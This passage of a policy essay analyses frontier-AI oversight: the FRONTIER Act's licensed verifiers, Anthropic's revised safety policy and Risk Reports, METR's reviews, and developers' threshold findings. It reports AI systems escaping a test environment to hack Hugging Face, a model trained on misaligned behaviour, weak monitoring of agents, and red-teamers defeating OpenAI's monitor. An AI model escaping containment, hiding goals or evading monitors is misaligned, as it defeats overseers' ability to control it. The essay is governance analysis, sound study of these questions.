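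The licensing rules give an IVO a reason to report any doubts about a developer's safeguards. The Under Secretary must revoke its license if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. But the IVO also depends on the developer for business, which gives it a reason to keep quiet. The bill leaves most of the rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary, and requires Congress's auditors to report annually on whether IVOs are still independent of the industry.

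### The supporters' case and the decision to release

Supporters mainly defend the bill as a way to keep regulation up to date. Fathom argues that AI changes faster than any law, so Congress should set one public standard and let licensed verifiers compete to find better ways to apply it. King thinks such a market would attract engineers from AI companies and experts from government safety institutes. He traces the idea to legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, who proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2023.

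OpenAI's support is more surprising, because the company would have to submit to the reviews. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, endorsed parts of the bill in September. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, the company had never supported a federal requirement for third-party assessment before. A few days earlier, Lehane (2026) had written in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing the most serious risks. He preferred a federal requirement to state ones because it could set consistent standards for assessors' qualifications and access to sensitive information.

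A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act by comparing AI developers with Boeing, drug companies and public companies, none of which may approve their own work. The comparison with Boeing and drug companies makes the bill seem stricter than it is. A new airliner or drug needs government approval before it goes on sale, whereas the bill lets a developer release a model without waiting for approval. An IVO is more like a company's financial auditor, who gives an opinion on the accounts while the company continues to trade.

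Opponents have criticized this difference. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that developers would still decide whether to release a dangerous model, weighing the risks and benefits themselves despite a strong incentive to release. ARI acknowledges that the government could halt a release, but does not think this makes up for leaving the first decision to the company. It also warns that the market for verifiers will take years to develop, while the limits on state law would apply immediately.

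The timing of the reviews strengthens ARI's objection. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, so an IVO reporting every six months could be assessing one model when the company released its successor. The Under Secretary may order an extra assessment at any time, but the developer does not have to wait for it. Requiring the IVO's opinion before each release would answer the objection, but it would delay every release by the largest developers, including the many that turn out to be safe. Rivals in the same tier would face the same delay.

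### Weighing benefits against risk

IVOs also apply a different standard from a capability threshold. They assess whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as safeguards good enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is.

Two models with the same dangerous ability fall on the same side of a capability threshold, but one may pass the bill's standard while the other fails, because the standard weighs expected harm against expected benefits. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $20 billion and could contribute to a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. If its safeguards keep the chance of that catastrophe at 1 percent, the expected harm is $10 billion and the model passes. At 3 percent, the expected harm is $30 billion and it fails. But a more useful model with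 expected benefits of $50 billion would pass at 3 percent. A developer could therefore justify more risk by building a more valuable product. Read literally, the standard would not require another safeguard, even a cheap one, once the expected benefits exceeded the expected harm.

This standard has an advantage in the zone of ambiguity, because an IVO can give weight to the possibility of a dangerous capability without having to declare it present or absent. But the IVO needs an estimate of the risk, and Koessler and colleagues judged such estimates too unreliable to base decisions on. If the chance of catastrophe in the example could be anywhere from 0.1 to 5 percent, the expected harm is between $1 billion and $50 billion, and the IVO cannot tell whether the model with $20 billion in benefits passes.

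The estimate of benefits also leaves room for judgment. The bill does not define benefits or specify who must receive them, and the developer will usually know most about how customers use its product. A developer that could no longer influence the finding by underestimating the danger might still do so by overestimating the benefits.

### Other ways to involve an outsider

The FRONTIER Act leaves the threshold finding with the developer, as do the other main arrangements, although these differ in what outsiders contribute.

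| Arrangement | Who makes the threshold finding | What the outsider contributes | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The developer | Compliance audits and, for very large developers, reviews of adequacy | The Commerce Secretary, subject to later court review |
| AI Assurance Levels | The developer | Verification of its claims and comparison with standards | Nobody |
| American and British government testing | The developer | Test results and advice | Nobody, through the testing itself |
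| Anthropic's draft bill | The developer | Evaluation of its models and practices | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposed four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest level is an audit of a system over a limited period. The highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. The levels grade how much confidence an audit justifies, not how dangerous a model is. An auditor working at a high level could give the public good reason to believe or doubt a developer's threshold finding, but would be checking a claim the developer had already made.

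One advantage of government testers is that developers do not choose or pay them. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has served as the federal government's voluntary testing ground. A June executive order set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). CAISI has no legal power to regulate. A House committee voted in June to establish the center in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines an OpenAI blueprint that would strengthen CAISI.

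Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement with their developers. It has described its work as a secondary check and leaves responsibility for a model's safety and release with the company. If either government published its own threshold findings, a developer would find it harder to deny that its model has a dangerous capability. But as long as testing is voluntary, a developer that expects an embarrassing result can decline to take part.

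The US government has effectively removed a model from the market without any such process. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model over a vulnerability, which in practice forced the company to withdraw public access, according to the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI). Commentators disagreed about how serious the vulnerability was. LawAI concluded that Congress urgently needs to create a proper framework for such decisions.

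That episode helps explain the bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published in October. In June the company had called for mandatory independent testing and for government authority to block or delay dangerous releases, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also recommended regular risk reports. The draft bill keeps a role for outside evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. But evaluators would not need a license, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that they could certify themselves. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who predicts that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.

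Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe before it could block the model. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider an order's harm to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic promised to revise the draft's limits on state law after several days of criticism.

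A court hearing would protect a developer from an official who abused the emergency power, which the export controls make a reasonable concern. The FRONTIER Act addresses this concern by limiting how long orders last and letting the developer challenge them afterward, so that a dangerous model need not stay in use during the legal dispute. Anthropic's version would also make an evaluator's adverse report less damaging to the developer, because the government would have to prove the case from the beginning. The company would then have less reason to hide evidence from its evaluator, but it would also be under less pressure to act on the evaluator's finding.

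## The case for detaching the finding from automatic consequences

The first four proposals keep the rule that a concession triggers stronger safeguards, a delay or both. A fifth would drop it. The developer would still test its models and publish its findings, but it would decide separately what to do about them and explain its decision. Supporters expect a developer to describe a danger more honestly if doing so does not commit it to a pause or to safeguards it cannot build.

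Detaching the finding from automatic consequences lowers both S and D in the inequality above. Suppose, with the same invented numbers, that a developer who concedes need only write reports and meet some modest safety goals, so that S falls from 40 to 10 and D from 100 to 0, while L stays at 30. The model is then in use without the full safeguards, so the developer bears H, its own share of the harm, whichever finding it makes. Conceding costs 10 + 0 + 30 + 20 = 60, and denying still costs 70. Legal exposure could easily close this narrow margin, because a developer that records a danger and releases the model anyway gives a victim's lawyer better evidence than one that records it and waits. If this raised L by more than 10, the developer would go back to denying.

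Anthropic adopted a version of this proposal in February 2026, so there is now some evidence of how it works.

### What Anthropic dropped and what it kept

Anthropic had described its old policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this to mean that it would pause if the safeguards were not ready. Williams and Freund list what the new version removed:

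- the language that implied a pause
- the required safeguards for capabilities beyond the next level
- the company's own commitment to protect model weights against theft by states, which became a recommendation for the whole industry
- a promise to explain in full how it had made the risk acceptable once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher
- radiological and nuclear weapons as categories of risk, with no explanation.

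Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It promises, whatever its rivals do, to maintain protections against known chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as those it first applied in 2025. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons of these kinds, the same protections would cover a wider range of uses. The company also kept an officer responsible for the policy, a channel for staff to report violations anonymously, and a yearly outside check on whether it followed its own procedures.

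Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April, it stated that it may pause even when the policy does not require it, and gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, its separate oversight body, the power to request an outside review. The July revision requires Anthropic to disclose when it has redacted a public Risk Report. It also requires the unredacted version to go to at least 200 staff, rather than to everyone with regular clearance.

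In July, Anthropic also changed its threshold for automated AI research. It now says the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stayed steady or slowed because other sources of progress were drying up. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of rapid self-improvement. That reading is defensible, but a developer that has removed the consequences of a finding can still make the finding less likely by changing the definition.

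### How Risk Reports, the roadmap and outside review work

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers every released model, and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier reports described. For each threat, the company estimates how much risk remains after its safeguards, says whether it believes it has crossed the relevant threshold, and explains whether the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from rivals' models. The chief executive and the responsible officer decide what to do next, so a bad assessment does not automatically stop a release.

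The safety roadmap is a public list of goals, most of which Anthropic can meet without slowing down. In February, the company set a goal of building an internal method by January 1, 2027 that could find ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its rewards program combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with the rewards programs it had run between April and September. Anthropic both chose the goal and judged whether it had been met. The roadmap is not binding, though the company says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot meet it.

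The policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and its public version is too heavily redacted for readers to judge whether the conclusions are right. Anthropic's executives, its board or the trust decide whether the redactions are that heavy. The reviewer sees an almost unredacted version, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and should publish its comments within 30 days.

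Karnofsky gave two reasons for setting the requirement so high. An unreasonable reviewer could do serious damage, because Anthropic could not rebut the review without revealing confidential details. Suitable reviewers are also scarce, because many Anthropic employees have social ties to the nonprofits that might do the work, and these employees could become major donors to them. Anthropic has invited reviews earlier than the policy requires. Even so, Williams and Freund concluded that the new system relies largely on self-reporting.

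### Why Karnofsky wanted the change

The pressure to find models safe, described at the start, was one of Karnofsky's reasons for the redesign. He also thought the old policy used one list of safeguards for three jobs: saying what would make AI safe worldwide, assessing Anthropic's risks in public, and pushing its staff to finish safeguards on time. A list that accurately described what would make AI safe worldwide set goals that staff had no hope of reaching. Work on the higher levels of protection lost urgency, and the company had to choose between projects that were unlikely to succeed and gradual improvement.

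The new policy has a separate document for each job. Karnofsky compared the roadmap to a runner's personal record, because a runner goes faster trying to beat that than trying to beat the world record. He expected much of the motivation that people had credited to the threat of a pause to come from embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews.

A Risk Report written under the old rules would constantly have had to argue that each model was below its threshold or that the safeguards met the requirements, because the alternative was a pause. Karnofsky said he would not have been excited to work on such a report. He also rejected keeping the pause commitment until it became a problem, because dropping it at the last moment would have shown rivals that companies can discard safety commitments as soon as they are inconvenient.

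### Honoring the promise, escaping it or dropping it

Williams and Freund compare three options Anthropic had. It could have paused as promised when its safeguards were not ready, which would have meant falling behind and, in the company's view, losing its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the promise but used the escape clause for cases where rivals were less careful, which would have encouraged it to understate how much risk its own models added. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer more transparency in return. They first reacted badly to the new policy but came to prefer this third option, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company will not follow.

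Their comparison may be unfair to the escape clause. In 2023, when METR and Karnofsky were promoting policies of this kind, METR said that a company using such a clause should explicitly tell its employees, its board and governments that its work was no longer safe. That would have been a much more prominent admission than a paragraph in a long report. Karnofsky now thinks that advice was too optimistic about both the tests and policymakers' appetite for caution, and he expects that invoking an escape clause today would alarm nobody.

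### Why a costly concession is more credible

The main objection to detaching findings from consequences is that admitting a dangerous capability becomes easy because the admission no longer means much. When a company stops selling its best product, outsiders have a strong reason to believe it has found something dangerous. If it publishes a warning but keeps selling, they have reason to think that the danger is tolerable or that the warning is for show.

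An invented example shows what an outsider can infer from each kind of concession. Suppose 20 of every 100 models are dangerous. If a concession means a pause, developers concede for only 6 of the dangerous models and 1 of the safe ones. If a concession changes little, they concede for 18 of the dangerous models and also for 32 of the safe ones, because they could not rule out danger.

| | Models conceded | Share of conceded models that are dangerous | Share of denied models that are dangerous |
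|---|---|---|---|
| A concession means a pause | 7 | 86% | 15% |
| A concession changes little | 50 | 36% | 4% |

A concession that triggers automatic consequences is much stronger evidence that a model is dangerous, but developers don't make one for 14 of the 20 dangerous models. When the consequences are detached, a concession is weak evidence of danger, though a denial becomes more reassuring. A government looking for grounds to restrict the whole industry would learn more from a concession that triggers consequences. Someone deciding which models to examine more closely would be better served by concessions that don't, since they identify nearly all the dangerous models.

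Williams and Freund think Anthropic is more likely to deploy models that pose unacceptable risks under its new policy. Under the old one, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have broken a public promise, which would have attracted scrutiny and possibly regulators. Now Anthropic can call a risk unacceptable in a Risk Report and still defend the release without breaking a promise, and they doubt this would get the same reaction. They also fear that companies which modeled their policies on Anthropic's will copy the weaker commitments but not the Risk Reports.

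The change has also damaged trust. Some people complained that Anthropic had let its promise appear more binding than it was, and Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for that impression. A Risk Report is only useful if readers believe it, and Anthropic's promise to be candid comes in the same document that withdrew the earlier promise. In October, Nathan Calvin of Encode listed the abandoned commitments among nine complaints about the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who defended the change as necessary for flexibility and listed choices that had cost the company money, such as its strict biology filters. Mowshowitz agreed that these choices had been expensive but thought other considerations had left Anthropic little alternative in several cases. If so, those choices are weaker evidence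 of the company's intentions.

### Whether Anthropic would have kept the old promise

Defenders of the change reply that the old promise was weaker than it seemed. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the escape clause had always made the promise conditional. Karnofsky did not believe any leading developer would slow down significantly because of a policy like this. He also thought a lone pause would probably help Anthropic's rivals raise money and recruit.

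This reply is consistent with the original argument for the change if breaking the promise would have been very damaging. Declaring a threshold crossed would then have been frightening even if nobody expected Anthropic to keep the promise, because Anthropic would have had to choose between a pause and a public breach. It could have avoided both by finding that the model was below the threshold. A promise that a company is unlikely to keep can therefore still distort its findings.

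### What the Risk Reports have conceded

Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, rated the risk from automated research as very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees conducted under the company's old policy. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several weaknesses in the survey. Its title named the safety level at stake, and one table of questions covered abilities "that we don't expect to see". The most important question was whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher with modest improvements to its tools, and the least alarming option was a chance below 50 percent. Five people initially gave more alarming answers, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify.

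The report then said that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In its review of the original version, METR (2026) objected that one of the five participants had never directly answered the question. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests and the model's months in public use. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the participants hard. The survey still resembles the pressure Karnofsky described, because the staff who designed it seem to have expected to rule the danger out.

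The August report conceded more. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on ai.rud.is, a personal blog about security, says that Anthropic raised its ratings for misalignment and for known chemical and biological weapons, though neither went above "low". The weapons rating rose because the company had found an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic also admitted that it had trained a model directly on misaligned behavior during a production run and had failed to monitor unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz wrote that he had been wrong to doubt the value of Risk Reports, because this one revealed alarming things that Anthropic had not been obliged to disclose.

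### METR's review of the misalignment rating

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August argues that misalignment is unlikely to cause a catastrophe because its models probably lack strong covert abilities and severe hidden goals, and would probably be caught if they did something harmful. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This inability argument will weaken as the models improve.

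Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples found only in the unredacted report, which they had read, led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had therefore given its reviewers information that made its safeguards look worse, but left it out of the public version.

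The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the report itself, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed no conclusions in response to its comments. Anthropic has since begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

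The higher misalignment rating is weak evidence that the new policy made Anthropic more honest. In October 2025, under the old policy, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". But Anthropic's models improved a great deal over the next nine months, so the company might have raised the rating in August 2026 even if the old promise had still been in force. The old policy also had no separate threshold for misalignment, so a worse rating would not automatically have triggered a pause. Bowman and colleagues published their report voluntarily, along with a review by METR, which suggests that Anthropic was already becoming more open. California's law has also begun to require summaries of internal risk assessments, and Williams and Freund note that these appear to cover similar material.

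### The November finding on automated research

A better test came in November, because it concerned one of the thresholds Karnofsky had said would be extremely damaging to declare. The current threshold for automated research is close to the highest one in the old policy, which also involved a doubling of the pace of AI progress. On November 10, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had said, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The policy allows both statements because the threshold covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects.

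Anthropic's August report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by July 15. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private report and thought the public version understated the acceleration, according to Zinner. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned toward the view that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July. Readers cannot easily judge for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

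Under the old policy, as Anthropic's staff understood it, this finding would have required a pause or a severe slowdown. The best evidence for the proposal is that Anthropic made the finding anyway. But METR had published its assessment five days earlier, and the finding appeared in a prospectus, where a company that hides a material risk can face lawsuits from investors. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website. The risk of being sued or contradicted may have prompted the disclosure as much as the new policy did.

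*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development. Supporters of detachment can point out that a developer with no general promise to pause conceded that it had crossed a threshold and then held back its products within three weeks. But the pause covers only releases, and much of the danger from automated research comes from models that a developer uses internally. Amodei still considers a halt to development infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic can also end the pause when it chooses, whereas its old policy required adequate safeguards first, which gave outsiders some basis for objecting if the company resumed too early.

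## Which cost holds developers back: the record of declared thresholds

Which of the five proposals would help most depends on whether lost business (D), the expense of safeguards (S) or legal exposure (L) does most to stop developers from conceding dangerous capabilities. The findings developers have published since May 2025 are a partial test of this. Most of the entries below come from the developers' own announcements and system cards, the safety reports they publish with a new model.

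| Date | Developer and model | Threshold | Finding | Safeguards ready? | Visible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Help with weapons of mass destruction | Undetermined, treated as reached | Yes | Moderate extra computing, some harmless requests blocked |
| June and August 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think | Cyberattacks (Pro), weapons (Deep Think) | Early warning below the threshold | Not yet required | None |
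| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | High, biology and chemistry | Treated as reached | Yes | None |
| November 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | High, cybersecurity | Not reached | Not required | None |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cybersecurity | Cannot rule out, treated as reached | Yes for misuse, disputed for internal use | Extra checks on users, a legal complaint |
| April 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Known chemical and biological weapons | Probably reached | Yes | No general release, for a separate reason |
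| July 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Known and novel chemical and biological weapons | Known: treated as reached. Novel: not reached | Yes | None |
| August 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | Cannot rule out | No | Internal work paused |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | Reached | Yes | Delay, restricted cyber abilities |
| September 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | Known chemical and biological weapons | Treated as reached | Yes | None |
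| November 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Novel weapons, automated AI research | Not reached | Not required | None |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, the company as a whole | Automated AI research | Reached | No fixed requirement | Pause in releases three weeks later |

Google DeepMind sets an alert level below each threshold to give itself time to prepare. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert level for cyberattacks, the company promised to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. Reporting a growing danger this way puts little burden on a developer, because the alert triggers only preparation.

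Many developers are missing from the table. DeepSeek and Zhipu, two leading Chinese companies, were not among the twelve developers whose safety policies METR reviewed in 2025, so they had no published thresholds to cross. Others have thresholds but little evidence to compare with them. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one experiment by Anthropic that measures how much a model helps people plan a biological attack, and none by DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. All had ordinary internet access, and some could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. A developer that runs no such trial is less likely to get a result that forces a concession, though it also has less evidence with which to rule out the danger.

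### Whether safeguards came first

In most cases the developer had its safeguards in place when it announced the concession. Anthropic had judged that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the third level of its safety standards, but that a later model soon might. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company therefore began implementing that level before any model required it. By the release of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had classifiers for weapons questions and more than 100 security controls, including a rule requiring two people to approve access to the model's weights. Its protection against sophisticated insiders still needed work. Anthropic also reserved the right to remove the new protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

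OpenAI prepared similarly. It described its planned biology safeguards in June 2025 and applied them to ChatGPT agent a month later. For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes months of work by teams across the company before the February launch. OpenAI itself judged the result good enough. Testers who spent 1,375 hours attacking its main monitor found six prompts that worked on every sample request, and Britain's AI Security Institute developed another general method in about ten hours. OpenAI released the model anyway, planning to fix the weaknesses afterward and relying on other safeguards to catch misuse.

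Developers would produce this order of events if they put off conceding until their safeguards were ready, but the way they publish would also produce it. A developer usually announces its finding in a system card on the day of release, and its policy forbids releasing a dangerous model without safeguards. So a concession in a system card will coincide with finished safeguards even if staff reached the finding months earlier and the company held the model back in the meantime.

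OpenAI published cybersecurity test results for models on both sides of its High threshold. It described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and its successor, GPT-5.2-Codex, as very capable in cybersecurity but below High. It treated the next model in the series, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High because it was the first to pass all three of the company's sets of tests. The security company Irregular tested the models separately.

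| Test | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attacks on simulated networks | 47% | 53% | 80% |
| OpenAI: flaws in web applications | Not given | 87% | 90% |
| Irregular: simulated network attacks | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular: evading detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

OpenAI says GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency. Yet scores on the web application test, which OpenAI associates with consistency, rose by only three points. The large improvement was on the simulated network test, which also requires consistency but mainly measures whether a model can carry out a whole attack. In Irregular's tests, the older GPT-5.2 Thinking did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex in every category, though Irregular ran the two with different software. GPT-5.3-Codex also failed all of Irregular's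 longer, multi-stage scenarios. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* calls the High classification "a conservative deployment posture".

A skeptic could conclude that the classification changed when the safeguards were ready and that the model's ability had little to do with it. The jump from 53 to 80 percent makes OpenAI's explanation plausible too. An outsider cannot tell which explanation is right from these scores alone.

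Astra is the clear exception to the pattern. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) appeared on August 7, the day after the company concluded it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI immediately paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. Eleven days later, it reported that a significant number of these tasks were still on hold. OpenAI had therefore conceded that Astra might be at the Critical level before its safeguards were ready, and doing so disrupted its research.

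The concession cost OpenAI less than it would have a month earlier, because the Hugging Face incident had already forced it to pay for some of the new controls. In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. OpenAI says Astra was not involved.

### Delays and lost sales

Astra also provides the best evidence of lost time. Paganini (2026) reports in *OpenAI Pauses Astra Model Over Critical Cybersecurity Risk Concerns* that no AI developer had previously announced slowing work on a model specifically because of cybersecurity. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, four weeks after the first announcement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that the company delayed parts of development and release. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28 but was still holding back some smaller ones.

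OpenAI restricted Astra's cybersecurity abilities at launch and warned customers that its checks might interrupt legitimate tasks, including long-running ones unrelated to security. These are commercial burdens, but OpenAI's announcements give neither an original release date nor an estimate of lost sales, so nobody outside the company can calculate D.

The earlier concessions had little visible effect on sales. Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent went on sale with their precautionary labels. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in its own programming tool first and planned to offer it to other companies' software later, but in the system card it does not attribute the delay to the finding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the model was the company's first to reach High for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). His wording was firmer than that of the system card, in which OpenAI said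 only that it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. A label that implies exceptional skill may help sell a programming tool.

Some of the largest sacrifices had little to do with a threshold. According to *Section 1* of an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic limited the model's release in April 2026 to partners doing defensive security work because of the model's hacking ability. Its policy did not require this limit. *Section 2* reports that the model had probably crossed the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic already had safeguards for those. A developer may therefore accept a large D because it fears the harm or the damage to its reputation. If so, detaching findings from automatic consequences might not eliminate the delay.

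A developer can also avoid having to concede a dangerous capability by building a less dangerous model. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz attributes that model's relative weakness in hacking and biology partly to Anthropic's decision to avoid relevant training. Anthropic confirms that it did not specifically train the model for cybersecurity. This approach is good for safety because the model really is less capable, as the finding states. But the company loses sales to customers who wanted those abilities, and lists of threshold findings don't show that loss.

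OpenAI's lobbying after the Astra finding suggests that it cared about the burden on its rivals. In late August it asked California to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing, and to strengthen their security throughout development. The company had lobbied against the same law a year earlier (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Supporters of common requirements would predict this change, because OpenAI had just adopted such measures itself and would gain if its competitors had to do the same.

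Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, gave Quiroz-Gutierrez a less flattering interpretation, that the extra staff, technology and reviews could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, which would find them harder to afford. Kimura added that the rules might still be necessary. OpenAI's request is weak evidence about what had held the company back, because a developer could have made it either to be free to make honest findings or to keep out newcomers.

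### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Only one concession is known to have led directly to an accusation that the developer broke the law. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, soon after California's Senate Bill 53 took effect. Within days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that the release violated the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

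The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had classed the model as High in cybersecurity ability but used it inside the company without the special safeguards its framework called for at that level. The safeguards were a precaution in case a model acted deceptively, sabotaged safety research or concealed what it could do.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. The company said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model had both High cybersecurity ability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy and therefore did not require the safeguards. It acknowledged in the system card that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it.

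OpenAI's reply depends on another inability argument, which is fairly weak. In the system card, OpenAI admits that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on its experts' judgment and on substitutes, such as a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode did not find the framework ambiguous, and accused OpenAI of reinterpreting it instead of admitting that it had not followed its plan.

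The system card also says that OpenAI's monitoring of internal use checked the model's actions only after they happened. OpenAI itself said this monitoring would not have been adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. If the critics' interpretation of the framework is correct, OpenAI came close to admitting that the required protection was missing.

The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. No fine, lawsuit or official ruling on the complaint appears to have become public since. The complaint has therefore not settled whether OpenAI committed a violation or whether its interpretation was acceptable.

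The GPT-5.3-Codex case does show how a concession can create legal exposure. Had OpenAI found the model below High, the disputed safeguards would not have applied and the Midas Project would have had no basis for its accusation. The concession also made a second finding more consequential, because once OpenAI had accepted the High classification, it could avoid the additional safeguards only by finding that the model lacked autonomy. Clearer frameworks might have helped, but protecting developers from damages would not have, because the accusation was that OpenAI had broken a statutory duty.

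Despite the complaint, OpenAI made a more serious concession six months later. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the model's combination of cybersecurity ability and autonomy did require safeguards for internal use. OpenAI thus applied its disputed interpretation in a case where doing so burdened the company.

Other legal trouble has followed incidents. On August 4, a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face hack, faulting the company for failing to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). In a statement about the letter, the Iowa Attorney General's office accused OpenAI of downplaying the breach and responding vaguely. OpenAI was under this scrutiny when it announced its doubts about Astra three days after the letter. The federal demands for documents in October also followed a series of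 incidents.

### Labels that cost little

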